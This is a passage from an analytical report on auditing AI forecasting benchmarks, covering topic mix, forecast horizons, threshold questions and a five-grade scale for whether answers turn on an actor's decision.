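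Bosse and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the questions into 12 groups by similarity of text, then had GPT-5.2 name the groups. The largest was "regulatory and policy actions", with 22.5% of the questions. US government and public policy had 12.6%, macroeconomics and markets 11.7%, international security and diplomacy 11.2%, and court cases and investigations 10.0%. Governments, courts and diplomacy make up about 72% of the questions when the smaller groups on Gaza, Iran's nuclear programme, climate negotiations and elections are included. That is roughly ten times the share of politics in Prophet Arena, even allowing for differences in labelling.

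News reports are an obvious reason for this. Journalists write about governments more than about most other institutions, and an article about a bill or a court case usually mentions a decision still to come. The filters probably add to the effect. Governments and courts publish their decisions, so an agent can be confident of finding the answer. A question about a share price may fail the quality test because extra research does little to improve the forecast. Bosse and colleagues also wanted consequential questions, and criticise earlier automated benchmarks for relying on recurring data such as weather and share prices.

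The topic shares describe only the questions that passed the filters, so it is hard to say how much of the lean comes from the seeds and how much from the filters. Company seeds made up a fifth of all seeds, yet none of the 12 groups has a name that refers to companies or their earnings. Company questions may have failed the filters more often, or they may have ended up in other groups, for instance as questions about a regulator's decision on a merger. Publishing the topic shares before and after each filter would show how much the seeds and the filters each contribute, and would take almost no extra work with an automated system.

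Questions generated from news articles also reflect what was in the news when the system ran. The GDELT articles concerned events from the previous two weeks, and the Media Cloud articles were at most five days old. Gaza diplomacy made up 8.1% of the questions, Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather 5.6%, Iran's nuclear programme 4.1% and the COP30 climate conference 1.9%. A run in March would probably have produced fewer questions about hurricanes. Bosse and colleagues checked random pairs of questions within each group and found no duplicates, and 70% of the pairs were about completely different things. Still, a single development in Gaza could affect many of the 121 questions on that subject.

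BTF-2 has 1,417 questions, because Liptay and colleagues removed 82 of the 1,499, so the 22.5% for regulation may not be exactly its share in BTF-2. That share would be 18.0% if all 82 removed questions came from the regulation group, and 23.8% if none did. FutureSearch, the company that built both sets, describes BTF-2 as mainly about geopolitics, regulation and economics, but its examples also include the number of polio cases in Pakistan and the Golden Globe nominations for a television comedy.

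Questions drawn from news aren't always so heavily about policy. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) combines 248 questions from news articles with 97 from Polymarket. A language model proposed the news questions from groups of related articles, and a quality check scored them for clarity and for whether the answer could be measured and found. Of the 345 questions, 88 were about politics (26%), 58 about culture, 54 about health and 39 about sport. Most resolved between December 2025 and February 2026.

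This is a much more even spread than BTF-2's, although news supplied over 70% of the questions. The Polymarket questions may account for some of the culture and sport, but the counts combine both sources, so they don't show how much. The share of health questions is harder to explain that way, which suggests that the choice of articles and the wording of the instructions matter as well as the use of news. Chi and colleagues warn that their pool follows media coverage, with too many fast-moving public stories and too few questions from areas that journalists neglect. Talks that both sides keep secret would be an extreme case, and they are also where a forecaster most needs to understand each side's aims.

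An even newer pool, FABench, also automates the search for events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes a system that can find events, write questions and resolve them for any past date. The first release covers nine domains, and 54 of its questions are linked to Polymarket. The organisers could rerun the system for different dates to check how much the topic mix depends on a given week's news.

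### Having staff write the questions

Metaculus has its own writers produce and select the questions for its bot tournaments, taking some from the main Metaculus platform, where the public also forecasts. The company says its writers concentrate on important world events and largely avoid the entertainment questions that make up most of the content on prediction markets. It lists economics, politics, technology, war, elections, society, climate and science among the subjects.

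Metaculus selects questions by editorial judgement. It wants questions that bear on decisions, and its writers also produce questions for paying clients, so the pool probably reflects what policy-minded people consider worth knowing. That makes it a more promising place than an exchange's listings to look for questions about governments and firms. The pool is also harder to audit than one filtered by a program, because anyone can rerun the program's filter but writers seldom record the ideas they reject.

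Staff writers can help an organiser fill gaps because they can write questions about a bluff or a split cabinet even if no market lists it and no database tracks it. A language model could do the same with suitable instructions. A question pool copied from a market can contain such a question only if the market's users or managers thought of it first.

Metaculus's FutureEval programme draws on two pools of questions. The tournaments use questions that staff write and curate, while the model leaderboard covers most of the open questions on the platform. An audit of the tournament questions would therefore not describe the leaderboard's questions.

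### Comparing the topic shares

The table shows the largest groups in each pool, using the labels its researchers gave them. For ForecastBench and FutureX, it shows the split by type of source.

| Pool | Questions counted | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | 1,367 events resolved before 11 October 2025 | Sport 76%, entertainment 8%, politics 7%, other 9% |
| ForecastBench | 400 questions from 26 October and 9 November 2025 | Dataset questions 50%, market questions 50% |
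| FutureX | 534 candidates for one week in July 2025 | Website templates 93%, prediction markets 7% |
| Bosse and colleagues' set, the basis of BTF-2 | 1,499 questions written 27 September to 2 October 2025 | Regulatory and policy actions 22.5%, US government and public policy 12.6%, macroeconomics and markets 11.7%, international security and diplomacy 11.2%, courts 10.0% |
| WorldReasoner | 345 questions, most resolved December 2025 to February 2026 | Politics 26%, culture 17%, health 16%, sport 11%, finance 11% |
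| Metaculus tournaments | Described in general terms | World events, with little entertainment |

These figures differ in what they cover. WorldReasoner's cover its whole pool, Prophet Arena's are a snapshot of a pool that grows every day, ForecastBench's come from a sample that Murphy drew for another purpose, and FutureX's describe a single week. Several of these pools have added questions since, so anyone auditing them now should recount before relying on the percentages.

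The labels are a bigger obstacle to comparison. A question on whether American regulators will approve a new vaccine by the end of the year would fall under health in FutureX, which has a subcategory for vaccine approval. Bosse and colleagues' algorithm would probably have put it under regulatory and policy actions, and in Prophet Arena's four-way split it would most likely be "other". The same question would then count as policy in only one of the three pools.

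Bosse and colleagues' groups are especially hard to match with anyone else's because nobody defined them in advance. The algorithm grouped questions with similar text, and the language model then named each group. One group, with 6.5% of the questions, is called "sports and politics forecasts", so the shares don't show how much of the set is about sport.

Researchers also count different units. The 1,367 Prophet Arena events contained 72,136 yes-or-no markets, an average of 53 each. Counting markets instead of events could give quite different topic shares, because a tournament with many possible winners would count many times and a single match only once or twice. Yang and colleagues count events, which matches their scoring, since they first average the Brier score within each event.

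The pools also overlap. ForecastBench, FutureX and WorldReasoner all use questions from Polymarket, and ForecastBench also uses questions from Metaculus. A model's good results on several of these benchmarks are less independent than they look, because some of the questions may come from the same lists. Comparing pools with no source in common, such as Prophet Arena and BTF-2, is a better way to test whether a finding about one pool holds for another.

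To compare topics properly, an auditor can draw a random sample from each pool and have two people label all the questions using the same definitions, without seeing which pool each question came from. With 200 questions per pool, a share of 25% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish Prophet Arena's 7% for politics from WorldReasoner's 26%, if the gap remains under a shared definition of politics. Both figures could change if that definition stopped counting daily approval ratings and started counting vaccine approvals.

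## Coding how far ahead questions look and whether their dates are fixed

An auditor needs to code two things about each question besides its topic. One is its horizon, the time between the forecast and the date on which the question resolves. The other is whether the event already had a fixed date when the forecaster answered. Questions on the same topic can differ in both. For example, one question about a government might be about what its central bank will announce tomorrow, and another about whether it will start a war within five years.

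### Which dates to record

For every question, the auditor should record the forecast date, the closing date (the last day on which the event can count) and the resolution date. Mixing them up can change the recorded horizon by weeks or months.

ForecastBench builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due. If the auditor counted from the build date, a question that resolves a week after the forecast would seem to have a 17-day horizon.

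A closing date can also overstate how far ahead a question looks. One question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* asked whether China's army would invade, blockade or attack the main island of Taiwan "in the next six months". A forecaster updated their answer in November 2024, when the closing date was 1 January 2026, more than 13 months away. The forecast was apparently meant to be a rolling one, so the right horizon is the six months in the wording.

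The resolution date can mean the day the event happened or the day someone recorded it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that monitors American democracy, labels Metaculus questions by the day the platform recorded the answer, which may be later than the event. The day of the event is better for measuring horizons, because delays in recording the answer have nothing to do with forecasting.

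A benchmark's median horizon can be far from the horizons of most of its questions. Chi and colleagues report a median of 86 days for WorldReasoner, but only 32 of its 345 questions have horizons of 31 to 90 days, while 142 are shorter and 171 are longer. The researchers probably counted from the day each question opened. If so, 86 days overstates the horizon in most of their tests, because they usually set the agent's forecast date halfway through the window.

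The forecast date also affects how hard a question is. When Chi and colleagues moved the forecast date from early in the window to the day before resolution, the accuracy of three models rose from about 62–65% to 77–80%. One benchmark can look easier than another only because its organisers collect forecasts later.

### Questions asked and questions scored

ForecastBench asks for eight forecasts on each dataset question, at horizons of 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days (ten years). The horizons behind a published score can be much shorter.

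In Murphy's sample, the median horizon was about nine months for the forecasts requested and 30 days for those scored. He stopped collecting outcomes on 10 April 2026, two weeks before the first 180-day date, so only the 7-, 30- and 90-day dates had resolved. The 200 dataset questions called for 1,600 forecasts, and he could score 591 of them.

As of October 2026, no ForecastBench dataset score can reflect a horizon longer than one year. The benchmark's first round was in July 2024, so its first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts in 2034.

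Market questions have the same problem. Each ForecastBench round includes 250 of them, and about 100 per round had resolved when Murphy collected his outcomes. Most of those had horizons of one to five months. But his cutoff was five to five and a half months after the forecasts, so the five-month upper limit reflects that cutoff as well as the range of questions on the platforms.

The comparison with human forecasters also uses only questions that have resolved. Dominus found that 57 of the 90 market questions given to people in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026. The other 33 all have horizons of more than two years, unless the platforms cancelled some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's claim that AI has reached parity therefore has little bearing on long-range questions.

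Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* complained in April 2026 that the resolved questions leaned towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions. The firm has a commercial interest in this criticism, but Murphy's counts support it. New models are tested on even shorter horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, a model joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting forecasts. By then, only its 7- and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due.

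Scoring questions as soon as they resolve can also bias the sample toward Yes. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within a year, and 24 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. After five months, ten questions have resolved Yes and none has resolved No, because the other events could still happen in the remaining seven months. A forecaster who gave every question a 24% chance would be perfectly calibrated over the full set but would look far too cautious on these ten. An auditor can avoid this by including only questions whose closing dates have passed, and leaving out early Yes answers until then. The effect can't have dominated Murphy's sample, where only about 12% of market questions resolved Yes, but it could matter more in a pool with longer deadlines.

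Other pools have short horizons by design. Murphy also describes 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The organisers asked them between 22 April and 15 June, and all had to resolve by 1 July, so the horizon was at most ten weeks for the earliest questions and 16 days for the latest. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested agents on 831 questions from Polymarket, Kalshi and FutureX that all resolved within a week of the forecast.

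| Pool or sample | Horizons asked | Horizons scored |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench dataset questions, autumn 2025 | 7 days to 10 years | 7, 30 and 90 days |
| ForecastBench market questions, autumn 2025 | No common limit | Mostly one to five months |
| Metaculus bot tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Up to ten weeks | Mostly one to eight weeks |
| BTF-2 | Up to about 11 weeks | Up to about 11 weeks |
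| WorldReasoner | Resolved questions only | 41% up to 30 days, 9% from 31 to 90 days, 50% longer |
| Cao and colleagues' test set | Resolved questions only | Up to one week |

### Three classes of timing

To code timing, the auditor asks what a forecaster with a public calendar would have known on the forecast date. Most questions then fall into one of three classes:

- **Scheduled event:** the calendar gives the date, and no single person or body decides the result. Matches, elections and data releases belong here.
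- **Decision due:** an identifiable body has to decide by a known date, as at a central bank's rate meeting or in a parliamentary vote.
- **Nothing due:** the event will happen only if someone chooses to start it, and no calendar says when.

Cao and colleagues give the example of a scheduled event in which Apple's shares would or would not close above $300 on 19 May 2026. Their agent answered that day, when the previous close was $297.84. It estimated a 24% chance from the size of the gap and the share's usual daily movement, then lowered this to 19% after considering other news. The shares closed below $300. Karger and colleagues mention a much longer-range question, whether a Democrat will win the 2028 presidential election. This is also a scheduled event, because the law fixes the date and millions of voters decide the result. A forecaster has to think about the parties' strategies, but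 not about when the election will happen.

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions are clear examples of a decision due. Its committee publishes its meeting dates and must decide at each one whether to change the rate. Dominus describes a *Financial Times* test from July 2026 in which an AI system matched the market on these decisions. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

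Another question, generated from news reports, asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister on 17 July 2025. Parliament had to vote, so this is also a decision due, but President Zelensky had publicly named his candidate, Yulia Svyrydenko, three days earlier. The class depends on the forecast date as well as the subject. A question asked in June about whether Ukraine would change its prime minister that summer would have belonged under nothing due, and would have been much harder.

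In the Taiwan question, China's leaders would have had to order an attack, and they had no scheduled date for considering one. The Metaculus set includes a less extreme case, whether Harvard University would lose its tax-exempt status before 1 July 2025. President Trump had publicly threatened this, so forecasters had to judge whether he meant it and how fast the government could act. The date was only the tournament's deadline, and nobody had to decide anything by then. Coders should watch for such deadlines, because a question that says "before 1 July" can look as if it has a fixed date.

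Careful coders will disagree about some questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Nicolás Maduro would be president of Venezuela on 11 January 2025, the day after the scheduled inauguration. A useful rule is to code whatever could change the answer from the present state of affairs. Here that was an attempt to remove him, which had no set date, so the question is coded as "nothing due". The Nigerian strike question gets the same code. The union's two-week warning strike made a decision likely in late October, but nothing obliged the union to call another strike by any date. A pending court case counts as a decision due only if the court has a timetable that ends before the question's closing date.

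Hurricanes, sporting records and scientific discoveries don't fit any of the classes, because they have no set date and nobody can make them happen just by deciding to. Questions about them need a separate "other" category, or they will inflate the count of questions about people's initiatives.

### What fixed dates and short windows leave out

When a question has a fixed date, the forecaster already knows that something will happen and when. They don't have to judge whether other people will act at all or how long they will wait, which are two of the hardest parts of anticipating them. The American analysts who misjudged Khrushchev in September 1962 had no scheduled date to warn them that missiles were coming. A pool made up entirely of scheduled events and decisions due by a set date would never test whether forecasters can make these judgements.

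A question about a decision due still tests more of the blueprint than one about a scheduled event usually does. To predict what a divided rate committee will decide, a forecaster may need to know what each member wants and who is likely to give way. Such questions leave out the choice to raise the issue in the first place, along with most surprises.

Short windows make questions a weaker test of strategic understanding, even when no relevant event is scheduled. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government will impose a blockade within a year, and a forecaster who misreads its aims says 40%. On a one-year question, this mistake adds an average of (0.40 − 0.20)², or 0.04, to the forecaster's Brier score. If the risk is constant, the true chance over four weeks is about 1.7%, and the same misreading produces a forecast of about 3.9%, which adds less than 0.0005 to the score on average.

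A shorter question window also leaves less time for one side to act and the other to respond. The Nigerian union and the government took from October to December to reach an agreement, so a one-week question would have left out most of their exchange.

Crises can move much faster. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles six days later. A one-week question could have covered both moves, but only if someone had written it in time. With ForecastBench's ten-day gap, a question set built on the day of the announcement would have had a forecast date of 1 November, four days after Khrushchev agreed.

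Scheduled questions can still be hard and involve strategy. The COP30 climate conference had fixed dates in November 2025, but what its final text would say about fossil fuels depended on bargaining among nearly 200 governments. A deadline can even make strategy harder to discern, because it gives negotiators a reason to hold back concessions until the last moment. Questions that look far ahead, meanwhile, can involve no strategy. ForecastBench includes a question about whether the French town of Mont-de-Marsan will be warmer on a date up to ten years away, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The audit therefore needs separate columns for timing and deliberate choices.

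### How many questions have fixed dates

Nobody appears to have published a count of scheduled events for any of the main pools, but topic shares allow a rough estimate for some of them. In Prophet Arena, 76% of the events in the published sample were about sport. If nearly all of these were matches or tournaments, about three-quarters of the sample had fixed dates. The figure could be lower if many of the sports events were transfers or sackings, or higher once elections and data releases are counted.

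ForecastBench's dataset questions allow a firmer estimate, because most of them resolve from a data series on a date set in advance. Among the 200 dataset questions in Murphy's sample, the exceptions were 20 about whether a vaccine would be developed and five about whether a swimmer would keep a world record. The other 175 are scheduled events and make up 44% of the 400 questions in the sample. Any number of the 200 market questions could also have fixed dates, so the total share is between 44% and 94%.

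In the Metaculus set, topic labels don't show whether an event has a fixed date. Murphy's example of a macroeconomics question is whether South Sudan would ratify a trade agreement, and his example for financial markets is whether certain companies would be dropped from the Dow Jones share index. Neither event necessarily had a date, although one would expect scheduled events under both topics. BTF-2's large group of regulatory questions has the same ambiguity, because some regulators work to legal deadlines and others choose when to act.

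Questions that ask when something will happen test timing most directly, but they are uncommon. WorldReasoner has 21 such questions, or 6% of its pool, and Chi and colleagues grade them only as right or wrong. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked when a ceasefire or peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine would first take effect. To answer that well, a forecaster has to judge how long each side is prepared to hold out.

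## Coding threshold and numeric questions

All 175 fixed-date ForecastBench dataset questions in Murphy's sample are also threshold questions, which ask whether a quantity will be above or below a stated value. Despite this shared form, they differ in what a forecaster has to understand to answer them. A table of past values is enough for some, but others involve a number that depends on what a government or central bank decides.

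### Turning a data series into a yes-or-no question

The forecaster estimates the probability that the series value Y will exceed a reference value v on the resolution date r, or P(Y(r) > v) in Murphy's notation. In ForecastBench, v is usually the series value on the forecast date.

For the temperature question about Mont-de-Marsan, the forecast date was 26 October 2025, when the average temperature was 11.7°C, so v is 11.7. To estimate the chance that 25 November would be warmer, Murphy's program looks up every past day within ten days of 25 November. About 14 years of records give it roughly 270 such days. If *k* of *n* past days were warmer than v, the forecast is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The extra 1 and 2 keep the forecast from reaching 0% or 100% when none or all of those days were warmer.

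The counts here are invented. Suppose 40 of the 270 days were warmer than 11.7°C. The forecast is 41/272, or 15%. 25 November was in fact colder, so the squared error is about 0.02.

Forecasters can easily use the wrong reference value. The organisers supplied a temperature of 14.4°C with this question, but it came from ten days earlier, when they built the question set. Suppose that 150 of the 270 days around 2 November were warmer than 11.7°C, but only 60 were warmer than 14.4°C. A forecaster who checked the date and looked up the right threshold would say 56%, while one who used the same weather records but relied on the supplied figure would say 22%. The answer for 2 November was Yes, so their squared errors would be 0.20 and 0.60.

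### What solves each kind of series

Murphy reports results by source using the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. The table shows the index for his best system on four of the five databases, with 40 questions from each.

| Source | Subject | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score | Skill that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yfinance | Share prices | 49.6 | 0.254 | Recognising that the direction is unpredictable |
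| FRED | Interest rates, exchange rates and other economic series | 53.2 | 0.219 | Telling a trend from noise |
| DBnomics | Temperatures in France | 60.8 | 0.154 | Using seasonal records |
| Wikipedia | Vaccines, chess and swimming | 83.0 | 0.029 | Knowing how rarely things change |

The share-price result is no better than chance. Prices follow something close to a random walk, so past movements are almost no help in predicting whether the next one will be up or down. The sensible forecast is therefore near 50%, and a system that gives it shows restraint but no insight into companies. The usual tendency of shares to rise didn't help either, because only about a third of the share questions in Murphy's sample resolved Yes, compared with about 58% of earlier ones.

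FRED's series are a little more predictable. Of the 36 in the sample, Murphy judged that about eight had strong trends, 18 were effectively random walks and the rest fell in between. His program estimates the probability by giving a quarter of the weight to a straight line through recent values, half to how often the series exceeded the threshold at the same time of year in the past, and a quarter to a fixed 50%. The language model receives this estimate along with the data.

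Every ForecastBench question from DBnomics is about the temperature at a French weather station. Murphy found that language models struggled with seasonal data, so his system bypasses them and submits the result of the calculation described above. That calculation alone scored 59.1, while Cassi AI's system scored 51.0. So a developer can gain eight points on these questions by adding a short statistical program, without improving the model's judgement.

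The temperature questions are also not independent of one another. The sample covers 29 stations, and the average correlation between pairs is 0.93. If the forecast date is unusually cold across France, most stations will probably be warmer a week later. In the October set, 19 of the 20 temperature questions resolved Yes, apparently on the first resolution date.

Wikipedia questions are easy to score well on because their base rates are extreme. The 20 vaccine questions covered periods of one to three months, and all resolved No. Ten others, on whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%, also all resolved No. All five swimmers kept their world records. Only the remaining five questions, about chess players' world rankings, had very uncertain outcomes. If Murphy's system made no errors on the first 35, its average Brier score on those five was about 0.23, barely better than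 answering 50% every time. A system could therefore get an index of 83 with almost no skill on the five uncertain questions.

ForecastBench has two question templates for ACLED, and each accounts for half of the 40 questions in the sample. The first asks whether events will exceed ten times their recent average. For example, one question asked whether Finland's conflict deaths over 30 days would exceed ten times the sum of its monthly average and one. None of these 20 questions resolved Yes. The second template asks whether events will exceed the average. Surprisingly, only five of those 20 resolved Yes, probably because a few violent months raise the average above the level of a typical month.

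All the systems Murphy compared did well on the ACLED questions, and so would a forecaster who knew only the base rates. But he considers the second template a real test of whether an agent understands recent events in a conflict. Those 20 questions come closer to testing political understanding than any others in the dataset half of the sample, although they still ask how much violence or protest there will be rather than what anyone will decide.

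Forty questions per source is a small sample, and the results could differ in another season. Murphy later ran his system on 23,150 resolved outcomes from March 2025 to April 2026. Dataset questions in his original sample were slightly harder than those in the larger set, by 1.2 index points, so he hadn't picked an unusually easy batch.

### Questions that ask for a number

In some benchmarks, forecasters predict the number itself. One example in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* is the average American petrol price for April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. Forecasters answer with a probability distribution over the possible prices, which gives the chance that the price will exceed any threshold, such as $4. A numeric question therefore tests more fully than a single threshold whether forecasters know how uncertain they should be.

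Metaculus compares its bot team with its professional forecasters (the Pros) using 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. For a numeric question, these are the probability densities at the true value. If the true value is $4.10 and the bots' density there is twice the Pros', the bots gain 69 points. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. The table gives the average score for each answer format, with the number of questions in brackets.

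| Answer format | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (21) |

The bots improved in every format and moved ahead on numeric questions. Metaculus warns against putting much trust in these comparisons because the samples are small. It didn't calculate a confidence interval for the numeric result because the scores were too few and too irregular for its usual method.

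Bots may also have an unfair advantage on some numeric questions. When the answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can put a spike of probability on each whole number and none in between. This raises its score without improving its forecast. Humans can't easily do the same because they enter their distributions by clicking. Metaculus calls these spiked distributions "porcupine distributions" and changes a question's format when it finds the problem, but any cases it missed would favour the bots.

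Software faults may partly explain the poor results of 2025. In Metaculus's survey of that season's prize-winners, one developer said about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, often because the model listed its percentiles in the wrong order. Another developer's biggest loss came from an error in handling figures in millions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) reports that several winners in autumn 2025 found the numeric part of Metaculus's template bot inadequate. These faults are a clear case of Messick's construct-irrelevant variance, because fixing them would raise a bot's score without making it better at judging events.

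Scoring rules for numeric answers need checking too. In *FutureX-Pro* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which extends FutureX to specialist fields, models predicted share prices for 150 American and Chinese companies. A forecast lost 20 of its 100 points for each percentage point of error, so anything 5% or more from the true price scored zero. The best model averaged 46 on prices for a single day. The researchers argue that high scores under such a strict rule reflect "genuine market insight", but a model could get them by looking up the latest price and repeating it, which would score 70 if the share moved 1.5% by the target date.

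*FutureX-Pro* also asks for distributions, for example over how many units of a product the shopping site Temu will have sold. The score is the sum of *pᵢSᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability given to each figure and *Sᵢ* is what that figure would have scored as a single answer. Under this rule, even an uncertain forecaster does best by putting 100% on one figure, because spreading the probability only averages the best guess with worse ones. Most models scored higher with distributions than with a single answer. The researchers interpret this as good calibration, but the scores are weak evidence of it because the rule doesn't reward calibration.

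### Numbers that someone decides

The numbers so far have mostly come from weather, markets or the actions of many people, but a threshold question can also be about a number that one body sets. Suppose a central bank has kept its policy rate at 4.25% for the past 100 days, and a question asks whether the rate will be above 4.00% at the end of the month. The formula for the temperature question would give 101/102, or 99%, even if the bank's governor had just signalled a cut at next week's meeting. Only the bank's committee can change the rate, by vote, so this is a choice question in the form of a threshold.

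Murphy gives a less clear-cut example, the question of whether the interest rate on six-month US Treasury bills would rise after 26 October 2025. The rate had fallen from about 5.25% in 2024 as the Federal Reserve cut rates. The question resolved Yes for 2 November, after a brief rise, and then No for later dates as the decline resumed. Murphy reasonably treats the decline as a trend that past data partly predicts, but it was largely the result of a committee's decisions. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend could be right for months without thinking about the committee, and then fail to predict when it would change course.

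Traders set the rate on Treasury bills, buying and selling according to the cuts they expect from the Federal Reserve. The bill rate may therefore barely move when the Federal Reserve makes a cut that everyone expected. A coder should record the bill rate as a data series influenced by a decision, and the policy rate, which the Federal Reserve's committee sets, as a decision.

Questions about tariffs and troop numbers need similar care, because the coding can depend on where the threshold is set. Whether the US tariff on a country's steel will exceed 25% depends on what the US government decides. But the average tariff collected on all imports can change by a fraction of a percentage point because companies buy different goods. The number of troops stationed abroad can also vary by a few hundred as units rotate. Rotation alone may take the number below a threshold set just under the current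 level, while a fall to half that level would normally require an order to withdraw.

The opposite mistake is to treat a question as a test of political judgement because it mentions politics. Murphy's sample has 66 questions under "Geopolitics & Conflict", and the 40 ACLED questions almost certainly belong there. If all of them do, 61% of the group are questions about event counts, and nearly a third of the group are about tenfold increases that never happened. Another ACLED question asked whether Sri Lanka would have more protests than its recent average. This is a data series because no single body decides how many protests a country has, even though each protest has organisers with their own aims. A count of university strikes in Nigeria could be different, because one union's executive can call a nationwide strike.

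A question's answer format is no more reliable than its topic for telling whether the outcome depends on someone's decision. Among Metaculus's examples from spring 2026, a yes-or-no question asked whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, which depends on a government decision. A multiple-choice question asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, which isn't something anyone decides.

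For each threshold or numeric question, the coder should record the question's form in one column and what moves the number in another. For a threshold question, the coder can fill in the second column by completing the sentence "The number would cross the threshold if…". For Mont-de-Marsan, the ending is "the weather turned warmer", and for the policy rate it is "the committee voted for a cut". For a numeric question without a threshold, the coder can ask what would move the answer from the low end of the plausible range to the high end.

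## Coding whether the answer turns on someone's choice

The same sentence-completion test works for questions without a number, in the form "The answer would change if…". The ending often names a decision-maker, such as a government or a company. The column needs grades instead of a single "someone decides" label, because a rate cut that everybody expects and a threat that may be a bluff both depend on someone's decision, but forecasting them takes very different skills.

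### Five grades

The scale below is a working tool for auditing question pools. It isn't established, and nobody has tested how consistently coders can apply it. The examples are real questions. Those about the share index and the academic programme come from *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which tested language models on questions from prediction markets. FutureSearch gives the polio and Security Council questions as examples from BTF-2, and the trade agreement question is in the Metaculus set that Murphy describes.

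| Grade | What the answer turns on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No decider | Whether Pakistan's polio cases in 2025 will reach 35 |
| 1 | Many separate choices added up | Whether the S&P 500 will be above 6,050 on 13 June |
| 2 | A decision that is routine or already announced | Whether an academic programme that usually opens applications in March will do so again |
| 3 | A discretionary choice by an identifiable actor | Whether South Sudan will ratify a trade agreement |
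| 4 | A choice that depends on how another actor will respond | Whether the UN Security Council will adopt a Gaza ceasefire resolution without an American veto |

The coder works through up to three tests:

1. Could one person or body settle the answer by deciding something? If not, the grade is 1 when the answer adds up many people's choices and 0 when choices hardly matter.
2. If so, has that actor already announced its decision, or does it decide the same way nearly every time? Then the grade is 2.
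3. If the decision is still open, can the coder name a second actor, and a reply from that actor that would change the decision? Then the grade is 4. Otherwise it is 3.

The third test has to be strict because almost every government cares how others will react. A coder who can't say who would respond, and how, should stop at 3. The Security Council question passes because a resolution's sponsors must decide whether to force a vote and how far to soften the text, both of which depend on what they expect the United States to do.

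Questions graded 2, 3 or 4 are choice questions because an identifiable actor's decision settles them. In grade 2, though, the forecaster can usually predict that decision from the actor's announcement or habit. An auditor should therefore report both the share of choice questions (grades 2 to 4) and the share in which the decision is still open (grades 3 and 4).

### Six questions, coded

Three of the six questions come from the ForecastBench set dated 8 December 2024, and the other three come from the Metaculus set. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used the ForecastBench set to test whether the wording of a prompt affects accuracy.

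One question is whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand's airport will be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. Nobody can choose the temperature, so the coder stops at the first test and assigns grade 0.

**The 90-day average of a Federal Reserve rate, grade 1.** The question is whether the 90-day average of the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt, will have risen between 8 and 15 December. The coder should grade what is still open on the forecast date. The Federal Reserve's committee had cut rates in September and November and wasn't due to meet again until 17 December, so within the week only the trades of many borrowers and lenders could move the rate. The question shouldn't get grade 2 just because it names the Federal Reserve, whose rate decisions largely determine the level of the overnight rate.

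They could hardly have moved the average enough to make the answer Yes. Moving the 90-day window forward by a week drops seven days from mid-September, when the overnight rate was about 5.3%, and adds seven days at about 4.6%. The average falls by roughly 7 × 0.7/90, or 0.05 percentage points. A Yes would have required the overnight rate to jump by about 0.7 points without any decision from the Federal Reserve. A forecaster can therefore answer this question with arithmetic, without a view of what the committee will do.

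**Uber in the Turks and Caicos Islands, grade 3.** This question asks whether Uber will be available there on 1 July 2025. One company decides whether to enter a market, so the first test is easy to apply. The grade depends on the news at the time of the forecast. If Uber had already announced a launch date, the right grade is 2. If it was waiting to see whether the islands' government would license it over taxi drivers' objections, the grade is 4. Grade 3 is the default for a company's decision to expand when the coder finds neither kind of news.

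**A state of emergency in Samoa, grade 3.** The question asks whether a state of emergency will be in effect on 30 April 2025. This is a choice question whatever the circumstances, because a state of emergency exists only if a government has declared it. The Metaculus organisers asked their questions from 22 April onwards, which left at most eight days. If an emergency was already in force and due to outlast the month, the answer would change only if the government ended it early, and the grade would be 2. If it was due to lapse before the 30th, the government had to decide whether to renew it, which is grade 3. Governments declare emergencies almost automatically after a severe cyclone, so a forecaster considering a new disaster would be predicting the weather more than the government's decision.

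The doubts about Uber and Samoa affect the count of open decisions but not the count of choice questions, because both questions stay between grades 2 and 4. Coders should therefore work from the full resolution criteria and a few news reports from before the forecast date, since titles are often too short for them to tell grade 2 from grade 3.

**Harvard's tax-exempt status, grade 4.** President Trump made the threat after Harvard rejected his administration's demands. Harvard, the second actor, could give way, which would remove much of the reason for carrying out the threat, or go to court, which would raise the cost and delay the result beyond the 1 July deadline. A coder who thought the administration meant to punish Harvard whatever it did could reasonably choose 3. The grade is 4 because the threat was part of a dispute over demands, and such threats are normally meant to change what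 the other side does.

The question of whether Ukraine will regain Crimea before the end of 2024 has grade 4 because the answer depends on how two governments respond to each other. Ukraine could regain the peninsula by force, against whatever defence Russia chose to put up, or through an agreement that Russia accepted.

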